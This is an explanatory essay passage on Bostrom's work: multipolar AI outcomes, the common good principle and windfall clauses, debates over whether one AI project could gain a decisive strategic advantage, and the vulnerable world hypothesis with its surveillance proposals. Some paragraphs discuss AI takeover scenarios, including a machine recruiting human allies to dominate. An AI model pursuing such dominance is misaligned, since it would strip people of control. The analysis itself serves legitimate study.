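If the transition is slow, no project may get far enough ahead to form a singleton, and several superintelligent powers could coexist. Bostrom thought this outcome could also be bad. Once machines can do almost any job more cheaply than people, wages could fall below what a person needs to live. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as tractors and cars replaced them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote for pensions. Owners of capital would receive nearly all of a much larger world income, so even small savings could become a fortune. But without limits on copying, most digital minds could end up living at subsistence, as in the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario.

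A world still divided after the first transition might not stay that way, because research could then run thousands or millions of times faster than it does now, and a lead of a few days might be decisive when the next big invention arrived. This effect would disappear if secrets also leaked proportionately faster. Machines might also make large organisations easier to run. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Bostrom, suggested that a state could copy one loyal digital mind billions of times and staff its whole police force and army with it, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. He thought such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent.

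The powers could instead agree to limit what they built, but they would have to detect cheating. Bostrom thought reliable lie detectors would help, though he described how a leader could beat them by ordering a secret weapons programme, telling her subordinates to hide it from her, and having her memory of the order erased. If a single violation could be decisive, the parties would also need an enforcer able to overpower any of them, and he accepted that this enforcer would in effect be a singleton. He thought superintelligent negotiators might be better than we are at designing one that all the parties could trust.

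### The common good principle

Bostrom's main worry about competition before the transition was that each project would neglect safety to go faster. He reached the same result in a formal model with Stuart Armstrong and Shulman. A state that was falling behind might even attack the leader. He favoured collaboration because partners can go slowly and share what they learn about controlling the AI.

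Bostrom also thought a broad collaboration would spread the gains more widely, and he gave a moral and a prudential reason for wanting this. The moral reason is that everyone on Earth bears the risk of a superintelligence, including people who never agreed to it, so in fairness everyone should share the benefits. The prudential reason is that the universe seems to contain more than one empty galaxy for each living person, and most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion.

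The prudential argument works for people whose wants are limited. Bostrom noted that it does not work for a utilitarian who thinks a billion galaxies can hold a billion times as much happiness as one. The same way of counting makes his argument about astronomical waste powerful. Such a utilitarian might still want to share, because sharing makes a reckless race less likely.

Collaboration on this scale would be difficult. Bostrom suggested that the scientists in a joint international project might have to live in isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. He thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knew who would win the race. But an early joint project might bring superintelligence sooner, before anyone knew how to control it. So he proposed beginning with a moral norm, the common good principle, that developers should build superintelligence only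 for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals".

A firm could put this into practice with a "windfall clause", a promise to share with everyone any profits above a very high threshold, which in Bostrom's example was a trillion dollars a year. A firm that made $1.8 trillion in profit in a year would owe $800 billion, or about $100 for each of eight billion people. States could make a similar promise covering any output beyond, say, 90% of the world's total. The promise costs almost nothing to make, because few firms or states expect to reach the threshold.

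The principle requires little of its signatories. It governs only the purpose of the work, so a company could sign it and still race, refuse inspections and make all the decisions itself. A benevolent dictator could also comply, because the principle entitles humanity to the benefits but not to a vote. Bostrom admitted that the wording was vague and would eventually have to be turned into specific requirements that others could check.

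Rivals could even cite the common good principle as a reason to race. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, starts from a premise close to Bostrom's, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. It concludes that democracies must keep their lead over China. A government that believed no other country would share the benefits could sincerely endorse the principle and speed up AI development because of it.

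Enforcement is the harder problem. Bostrom wanted firms and researchers to adopt the norm voluntarily, and governments to write it into law and treaties later. A court could enforce a windfall clause against a company that was merely very rich, but not against a company or state with a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition nobody could compel it. An enforcer that can take as much tribute as it likes poses the same problem, and the promise would matter most when nobody could make the winner keep it. An early norm might still influence who builds the machine and what they want from it. Bostrom seems to have hoped so when he wrote that "where the mouth goeth, the mind might gradually follow."

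Bostrom described a group of countries that builds a superintelligence together but refuses to let the project become a "supercharged United Nations". He did not say that these collaborators should form a singleton. Yet he also wrote that a singleton is by definition a "highly collaborative social order", which would make a world dictatorship an extreme form of collaboration, even though people who obey because they have no choice are not collaborating in the ordinary sense of the word.

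### Could one project really pull that far ahead?

Robin Hanson had been arguing against this scenario for years. In late 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small project might build a machine that rewrote its own software, got better at doing so, and soon outstripped the rest of the world. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom splits on average 0.99 others but keeps growing at 1.01. He also pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

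Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, spread over many firms that trade with and copy one another. He imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon overtake the world economy. A sensible investor would doubt this. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s, had hoped to use its computer tools to get better at making tools. The tools were very good, but other people adopted them, and the laboratory never got far ahead. When Bostrom's book came out, Hanson wrote that he still didn't accept a "local explosion", in which a project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than one person to being stronger than everybody. He did not dispute that machines would eventually surpass people.

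Katja Grace (2014) made a similar point about Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book. Before the crossover, most improvements come from the outside world, which suggests that everyone else is improving at about the same rate. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would be worth a trillion dollars, less than the world spends on its armed forces. Even at ten thousand times, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose to it.

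A project would not need to outproduce the whole world, though. One member of Grace's group pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined OpenAI and then left over safety, answered that a machine might find human allies too. Christiano also allowed for one route to sudden dominance, in which AI research abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

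Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gave the most direct reply to Hanson's side. He accepted that progress might be gradual and spread over many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. At ten times the normal speed, a three-year lead would equal thirty years of ordinary progress, and at a hundred times, a lead of about four months would be enough. He argued that leads of that size have let one nation dominate others in the past. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten or more times faster, which is quite possible because a leading project would use the same fast machines and networks as everyone else. Some months later Kokotajlo decided that a key step was "importantly flawed". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he advised against including the post in a collection of the year's best work,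 restated the argument in an improved form, explained what was wrong with it and revised his overall view.

### The close race of 2025 and 2026

The last two years look more like Hanson's world than Yudkowsky's. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. In early September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored models from Anthropic and OpenAI equally, at 53 points, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month its page on Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 listed a score of 58. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download.

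So leads at the frontier have been short. It also looks much less likely than it did in 2008 that one person working alone will build superintelligence. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported plans for investment on a scale that no small team could match. Projects that need large data centers are also easier to monitor than people with personal computers.

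This evidence is much less relevant to Bostrom's argument, because he also expected rivals to look fairly close before the crossover. In his one-year example, the leader spends nine months improving mostly through human effort, and its six-month lead would look unremarkable for most of that time. Benchmark scores don't measure the ability to disarm a rival, and companies may have stronger models than the ones they sell.

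Bostrom's argument depends partly on how much of the research machines do themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the figure is rough. If it is anywhere near right, the crossover may be close enough to test the two views. Bostrom's model implies that the gap between the leader and its rivals will widen as machines do more of the research, while Hanson would expect ideas to keep spreading and the gap to stay about as narrow as it is now.

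## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

Superintelligence might end the division of power among states. Bostrom later asked whether some other invention might ruin civilization if power stayed divided. He circulated a working paper on this question in 2018, and *Global Policy* published the final version in November 2019.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. European ships and weapons had a similar effect on the peoples of the Americas and Tasmania, but those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom attributes humanity's record to luck, since nobody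 was checking the color of the balls. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

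Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he and Albert Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear research, the government would have had to close physics departments without explaining why. Groups of dismissed physicists would have discussed what the danger might be, and some would have guessed correctly. If a hundred people worked it out and each had a 3% chance of making it public, the chance that at least one did so would be about 95%. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

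Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom imagines executions on the spot, paid informers and police raids on private homes, and calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, countries break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. If the survivors later relearned how to make glass and electricity, the danger would return.

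The story is not evidence that such an invention exists. But it doesn't require anyone to be unusually stupid or wicked except the few people who set off the bombs, and Szilard could not have known before his walk that bombs would be difficult to make.

### The exact claim

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's formal version, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

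A world in that condition has limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. The world also has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states think their vital security is at stake. Finally, its people and governments have diverse motives. Many care a good deal about money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

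Every country in history is semi-anarchic by this standard, since people commit murder even in well-run ones. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers each state's incomplete control over its own people.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

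Most of humanity could survive such an event, so the threshold is well below extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version that requires an existential catastrophe, but he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. He points out that someone who values national sovereignty may still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

That seems right if people could later undo the change. But by Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a war that killed 15% of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, whereas a permanent world tyranny would be. Anyone who cares most about humanity's long-term potential, as his argument about astronomical waste recommends, might accept some risk of the war to avoid a smaller risk of the tyranny. The lower bar makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but also makes it a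 weaker reason to do anything irreversible.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability begins when somebody makes a dangerous discovery and ends if people later find an affordable defence. If no defence is possible and the knowledge survives, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

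### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still qualify. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, so the bomb might not qualify. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

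In the easy nukes scenario, a few hundred people could destroy civilization without ever meeting. Each destroys a city, some out of hatred or delusion and others for ransom or to see what happens. In his TED talk *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom said that any population of a million people will include some who would use such a power.

The number of people with access therefore matters a great deal. If one person in a million would use the weapon and only 10,000 specialists can make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1%. If ten million people can make it, somebody almost certainly will use it. Bostrom had already used the one-in-a-million figure on the Extropian list in 1997. He now thought the true share was plausibly higher, but he did not derive the figure from data on either occasion.

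In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even without unusual motives. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Like Gubrud, he imagines a world in which missile submarines are easy to track. In this world, missile launches are also hard to detect, and one explosion wrecks other warheads over a much wider area than in reality.

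Suppose a government in that world counts being attacked as a loss of 100 and attacking first as a loss of 20, because of fallout and the collapse of trade. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will attack, waiting carries an expected loss of 30, so it does better to strike. The rival can reason the same way, which gives each side more reason to fear the other. If both had submarines certain to retaliate, striking first might mean a loss of 90, and the government would wait unless it was more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. The imagined world may not be far from the real one. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for a time in the Cold War, the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

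He also places the race to build superintelligence in this class, because of the pressure on developers to neglect safety.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He admits in a note that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet, because the air once held about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. So he suggests a more realistic variant, a useful industrial chemical that is rare in nature and affects the climate only after a long delay.

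The fourth type, which he numbers 0, is an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. But in 1954 an American bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. If scientists had made a similar mistake about the atmosphere, the first nuclear test would have ended life on land in 1945.

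Bostrom doesn't think even this is a clean example of Type-0. If the scientists had calculated a 1% risk of burning the atmosphere, they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and rivalry would have been partly to blame for the disaster. He counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even if fully coordinated, because they misjudged the danger. His example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Published analyses put the chance close to zero, but they could contain a mistake, as the Castle Bravo calculations did.

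Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which a technology carries a hidden danger, fit the hypothesis awkwardly. Such a danger would make the hypothesis true because it would devastate a semi-anarchic world, but it would also devastate a world with perfect policing and a single government if that government made the same miscalculation. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition addresses malice and rivalry, but it helps with ignorance only if the new authority is more careful.

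### Earlier versions of the idea

Hansard (1945), the official record of the British Parliament, reports that Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords that November whether it is "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist" or whether it must destroy itself. He predicted that atomic bombs would soon become cheaper and more destructive, and he described the principle of the hydrogen bomb seven years before anyone tested one. He thought a ban that existed only on paper was useless, because a state planning war would lose more by obeying it than by breaking it, as in the arms race between North and South. He wanted one international body, strong enough to fight a great power, to be the only holder of atomic energy, which would have made it close to a singleton.

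The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, thought it impossible to guard against every future invention and wanted to deal only with known dangers. Bostrom looked for the general protection that Maugham had ruled out.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, credits Russell with an early expression of the idea, but notes that nobody before Bostrom defined it precisely or analysed it rigorously. It also repeats Toby Ord's explanation that the early discussions were all about nuclear war because people then knew of no other technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. Russell worried about states, so his concern is closest to Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. Bill Joy's fear in 2000 that new technologies would empower extreme individuals is closer to the "easy nukes" scenario.

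### Could people stop inventing?

Because the hypothesis is conditional, Bostrom can derive four possible routes to safety from it: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives so that nobody wants to cause the damage, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He thinks the first two can give only limited help.

Bostrom considers it unrealistic to stop all technological development, because that would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He also thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He finds it more sensible to give up a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could make bomb material easier to produce.

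A broader policy is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This can work even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because the order still matters. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1% chance of devastation every month until a defence exists. The total risk is about 21% if the defence arrives two years after the weapon, and about 11% if it arrives one year after.

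Bostrom rejects researchers' common excuse that somebody else would do the dangerous work anyway. He argues that a scientist whose work doesn't affect when a discovery arrives is wasting her time. If her work makes the discovery arrive sooner, she is bringing the danger closer, and even a month may matter.

The policy assumes that people can guess which inventions are dangerous, but in the original urn the colour of every ball is a surprise. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that offer some clue to their colours. A more serious limit is that some defences may never arrive. With the same 1% monthly risk and no defence, the chance of devastation within ten years is about 70%, and delaying the weapon only postpones the start of those ten years.

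### Could people stop wanting to destroy?

If one person can destroy everything, changing people's motives would remove Type-1 dangers only if it reduced the apocalyptic residual to zero. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5% or 10%.

He explains this only in outline, but it is possible to reconstruct the arithmetic. Nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. Given an invention that lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that the number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is then spread evenly over powers of ten. If that number lies somewhere between 1 and an upper limit, and no more people than the limit are willing to attack, then:

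risk = log₁₀(number of willing attackers) ÷ log₁₀(upper limit)

Suppose the limit is 1,000. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, devastation is certain. If only 500 are willing, the risk is 2.7 ÷ 3, or 90%, so halving the number of willing attackers cuts the risk by 10%. If the limit and the number of willing attackers are both a million, halving the number of attackers cuts the risk by 5%. These reductions are small because halving any number removes only about 0.3 of a power of ten, and the range covers three to six powers of ten.

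These figures depend on the residual being about as large as the upper limit. If only ten people were willing in the first example, halving that number would reduce the risk from 33% to 23%. If 5,000 were willing, halving it would not reduce the risk. Bostrom's estimate is therefore too pessimistic if very few people would carry out such an attack.

He sees more use for this approach while a technology is still difficult to use. If only the staff of certain laboratories could make a dangerous germ, screening job applicants could reduce the risk for a few years. The approach might also help where a safe first strike is possible, because only a handful of governments would have to become more peaceful. He says the danger would look much smaller if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

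Greater altruism would do much less about a problem like Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario. In a simplified example, a harmful product saves each user a fixed share of their income and devastates civilization if half the world uses it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world, partly because people give so little to global charity. If people became twice as altruistic and resisted any saving below 2%, they would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

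Several other familiar precautions are not general solutions either. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the materials are as common as glass. Careful risk assessment helps only if people act on the results. Deterrence works on most criminals, but a person in the apocalyptic residual may attack even if capture is certain. If a weapon is devastating and easy to make, the remaining option is to stop attackers beforehand, and every state would have to be able and willing to do that.

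## What did Bostrom say about universal surveillance and global governance?

In the second half of the paper, Bostrom discusses preventive policing and global governance, which he thinks could together protect the world from almost any black ball. No government has ever had either power to the degree he requires, and he calls their absence the "two Achilles' heels" of the present world order.

### Why punishment is not enough

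Punishment deters most thieves because they expect to live with the consequences, but it doesn't deter someone who wants to destroy a city and expects to die doing it.

Some of the people in Bostrom's scenarios would be easier to deter. An extortionist wants to survive and spend the money, and someone who is merely curious might reconsider. Bostrom allows for this by including only people whom no punishment would deter in his guess of more than one in a million.

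The police would therefore have to intervene after someone starts preparing an attack but before they carry it out. Whether they can depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from legal activities. A man fixing wires to a piece of metal between two sheets of glass might be building a bomb or mending a lamp. Bostrom still thinks a state making full use of today's technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 dangers, the class that includes easy nukes.

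### Which dangers need a global authority?

Domestic policing does little to prevent a "safe first strike", because the attackers are governments. Bostrom suspects such policing could increase the danger, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be harmful.

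A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution becomes "trivial". This is true only because the hard part is now creating such an authority and keeping it under control.

Bostrom thinks "worse global warming" would also require global governance, but no extra surveillance. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so officials can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. He thinks other Type-2b dangers might need closer surveillance. One is the "runaway mob", a gang that keeps growing because it kills anybody who refuses to join.

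Some dangers would require both universal surveillance and global governance. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, every state would have to watch its people, and a single state that failed to do so would endanger everyone else. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99% chance of running such a system properly, the chance that all of them did would be only about 14%. Bostrom writes that a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates. If the germ existed, it would be hard to disagree, but the voters of a well-run democracy would lose the right to decide how closely their government watches them.

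Bostrom thinks universal surveillance and global governance together would make it safe to continue scientific research even in a vulnerable world, though they would require still more intrusion than the inspections Bill Joy proposed.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them.

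In Bostrom's hypothetical surveillance system, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few who carry on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

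The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Unlike David Brin's reciprocal transparency, the system does not let ordinary people watch the authorities.

Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used. In another note he suggests showing a suspicious feed, without names, to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and sending it to the authorities if at least ten think it deserves investigation. This works fairly well if people's mistakes are random. If each viewer has a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3% of innocent feeds would reach the authorities. But if one viewer in ten would suspect any member of some unpopular minority, more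 than half of its innocent members' feeds would reach them.

Like Brin's drone on the ceiling, the tag would defeat encryption, because the authorities could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

Bostrom describes two ways a system of universal surveillance might come about. Societies could drift into it as people accept one convenient form of monitoring after another, until it is only a small step away. Or a frightening discovery could push governments into a crash programme to build it.

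### Would it cost less than 1% of world GDP?

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price were about $140 per person per year. He presents that price as hypothetical but thinks technology may soon make it possible.

World GDP is commonly calculated by converting each country's output into dollars at either market exchange rates or purchasing-power parity (PPP). PPP gives a larger total because it adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. Bostrom doesn't say which he used, and his note on the Panopticon says only that the implementation details are "for illustration only". The table multiplies $140 by the population figures in Statistics Times' *World population* and compares the result with both GDP totals in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

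| Year | Population | Total cost | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.73 billion | $1.08 trillion | 1.24% | 0.82% |
| 2019 | 7.81 billion | $1.09 trillion | 1.24% | 0.78% |
| 2025 | 8.23 billion | $1.15 trillion | 0.98% | 0.55% |

When the paper appeared, the claim held at PPP but not at market exchange rates, where the price would have had to be about $113 for it to hold. By 2025 it held on both measures, though only just at market rates and partly because of inflation. World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)* (2026) give nearly the same market-rate share for 2025.

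Market rates suit the Panopticon's cameras and computer chips, which countries buy on world markets, while PPP suits the wages of officers hired locally. The difference between the two measures is small compared with the uncertainty about the $140 figure.

Much of that uncertainty concerns false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly flags each of eight billion people once a month, and an officer needs ten minutes to clear each case. That would take 16 billion hours a year, or about eight million officers working 2,000 hours each. At $20,000 each per year, they would cost $160 billion, about a seventh of the total budget. If the software wrongly flagged everyone once a day, the officers alone would cost more than four times that budget.

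Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for these savings, which would be smaller in a poor country with a small police budget.

### Finding one person in a million

The United Nations projected in *World Population Prospects* that the world's population would reach eight billion in November 2022. One in a million people would then be 8,000. To stop all but one of them, the police would have to catch 7,999, or more than 99.98%.

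How many attackers a civilization could survive depends on the weapon. If each attacker kills a million people, 1,200 of them would have to succeed to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of humanity. Stopping 85% of the 8,000 attackers would barely be enough, and losing a thousand cities could still bring down the world economy. With a germ that kills billions, a single success would pass the threshold. Even if the police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each attacker, there would be a 55% chance that at least one got through. To bring that down to 1%, they would have to fail no more than about once in 800,000 attempts.

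The police could also make the opposite mistake and seize harmless people. Bostrom imagines frightened governments locking up anybody who, according to "unreliable indicators", has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city or worse. He predicts, without endorsing it, that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, 8,000 plotters would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one in every 10,000 people worldwide.

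Even that ratio requires very good evidence. A test that correctly identified 99% of plotters and 99% of innocent people would flag 7,920 plotters and about 80 million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. To raise the odds from one in a million to one in a hundred, an indicator has to be 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everybody else. Few people would call such an indicator unreliable. Plotters who showed no signs would still be free.

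Bostrom mentions some milder options. States could keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary materials, or make only those on a list of concern wear freedom tags. At $140 each, tags for 800,000 innocent suspects and 8,000 plotters would cost about $113 million a year, a trivial sum. But the list would be only as good as the indicators used to compile it, and the main advantage of watching everybody is that nobody has to guess beforehand who is dangerous.

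### Why build it before anyone needs it?

Bostrom doubts that waiting until somebody finds a black ball before setting up universal surveillance and global governance would work, even if a black ball would justify them. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger and could have greatly reduced it by scrapping most of their weapons, but they achieved only limited disarmament. He puts the cost of the nuclear arms race at well over ten trillion dollars.

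States need time to understand a problem, negotiate, answer objections at home and set up institutions. One government may change its mind while the others are still persuading the last to join. Bostrom acknowledges that the ozone treaty succeeded, but efforts on climate change have gone much more slowly. He thinks protection could be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious. It could even be needed before then if people deny the danger, or if governments cannot explain it without revealing how to cause it.

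Surveillance would also take years to build. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a biology paper and a blogger posting, a week later, a simple way to turn its result into a weapon. Governments might then have only hours or days to bring in intense controls.

Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, on "standby." This would already remove one part of the semi-anarchic default condition. But "standby" may understate what the example requires. Nobody could hand out eight billion tags in a few hours, so people would have to own them already, or live among sensors that only need to be switched on.

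Bostrom acknowledges the danger and quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sanchez imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove and useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because the system would already be in place for a later government to use.

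He suggests reducing the risk through "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system runs, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He leaves open how likely this is to work. He adds in a note that other governments might copy even a well-behaved system without its safeguards.

Bostrom's best reply is that the alternative also risks tyranny. A careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one that frightened governments would build hastily in a crisis.

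Whether to build a surveillance system in advance depends partly on how likely it is to be seized and how bad tyranny would be compared with devastation. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a black ball appears this century. If no surveillance system is ready, half of those cases end in devastation. In the other half, governments rush a system into place, and half of those systems become tyrannies. The world then has a 5% chance of devastation and a 2.5% chance of tyranny. Now suppose a standby system would always prevent the devastation, but somebody might seize it whether or not a black ball appeared. If devastation and tyranny are equally bad, the standby system is worth building as long as its chance of being seized is below 7.5%. If the tyranny would be permanent and ten times as bad as a disaster from which the survivors recover, the limit falls to 3%.

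Nobody knows the real numbers, but the lower the limit, the harder it is to justify building the system early.

### A superpower would do

Bostrom's argument supports only certain kinds of power. Police would need to suppress acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, and a global institution would need to solve coordination problems that could otherwise devastate civilization. The institution would not have to make states cooperate on anything else.

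Global governance would not have to be legitimate. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom writes, one superpower would in theory be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He notes that this might be faster than negotiation, and that if one country had so much power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist. By his earlier definition, such a country would be close to being a singleton.

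This follows because he asks only what would prevent devastation. But rivals would have good reason to stop any country from becoming that dominant, and their struggle could lead to a "safe first strike" or a reckless arms race. In his note on singletons, Bostrom had warned that trying to create one by force could be very dangerous. In the 2019 paper he doesn't discuss how the superpower would reach its position.

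### What he claimed and what he left open

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether these powers would be desirable overall.

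A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, says that Bostrom "argues for enlarged state capacity". He does argue that there is considerable reason for it, but the summary omits his refusal to give a verdict.

His direct advice is much more modest. He suggests starting with partial measures where black balls seem most likely, especially in biotechnology. Companies could check their customers more carefully, laboratories could screen staff, and a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order so that fewer people owned the machines. He also wants states to use peaceful periods to build better ways of settling disputes. None of these measures requires people to wear surveillance tags. But he ends by reminding anyone who can influence policing or global governance on a large scale that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection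 against black balls.

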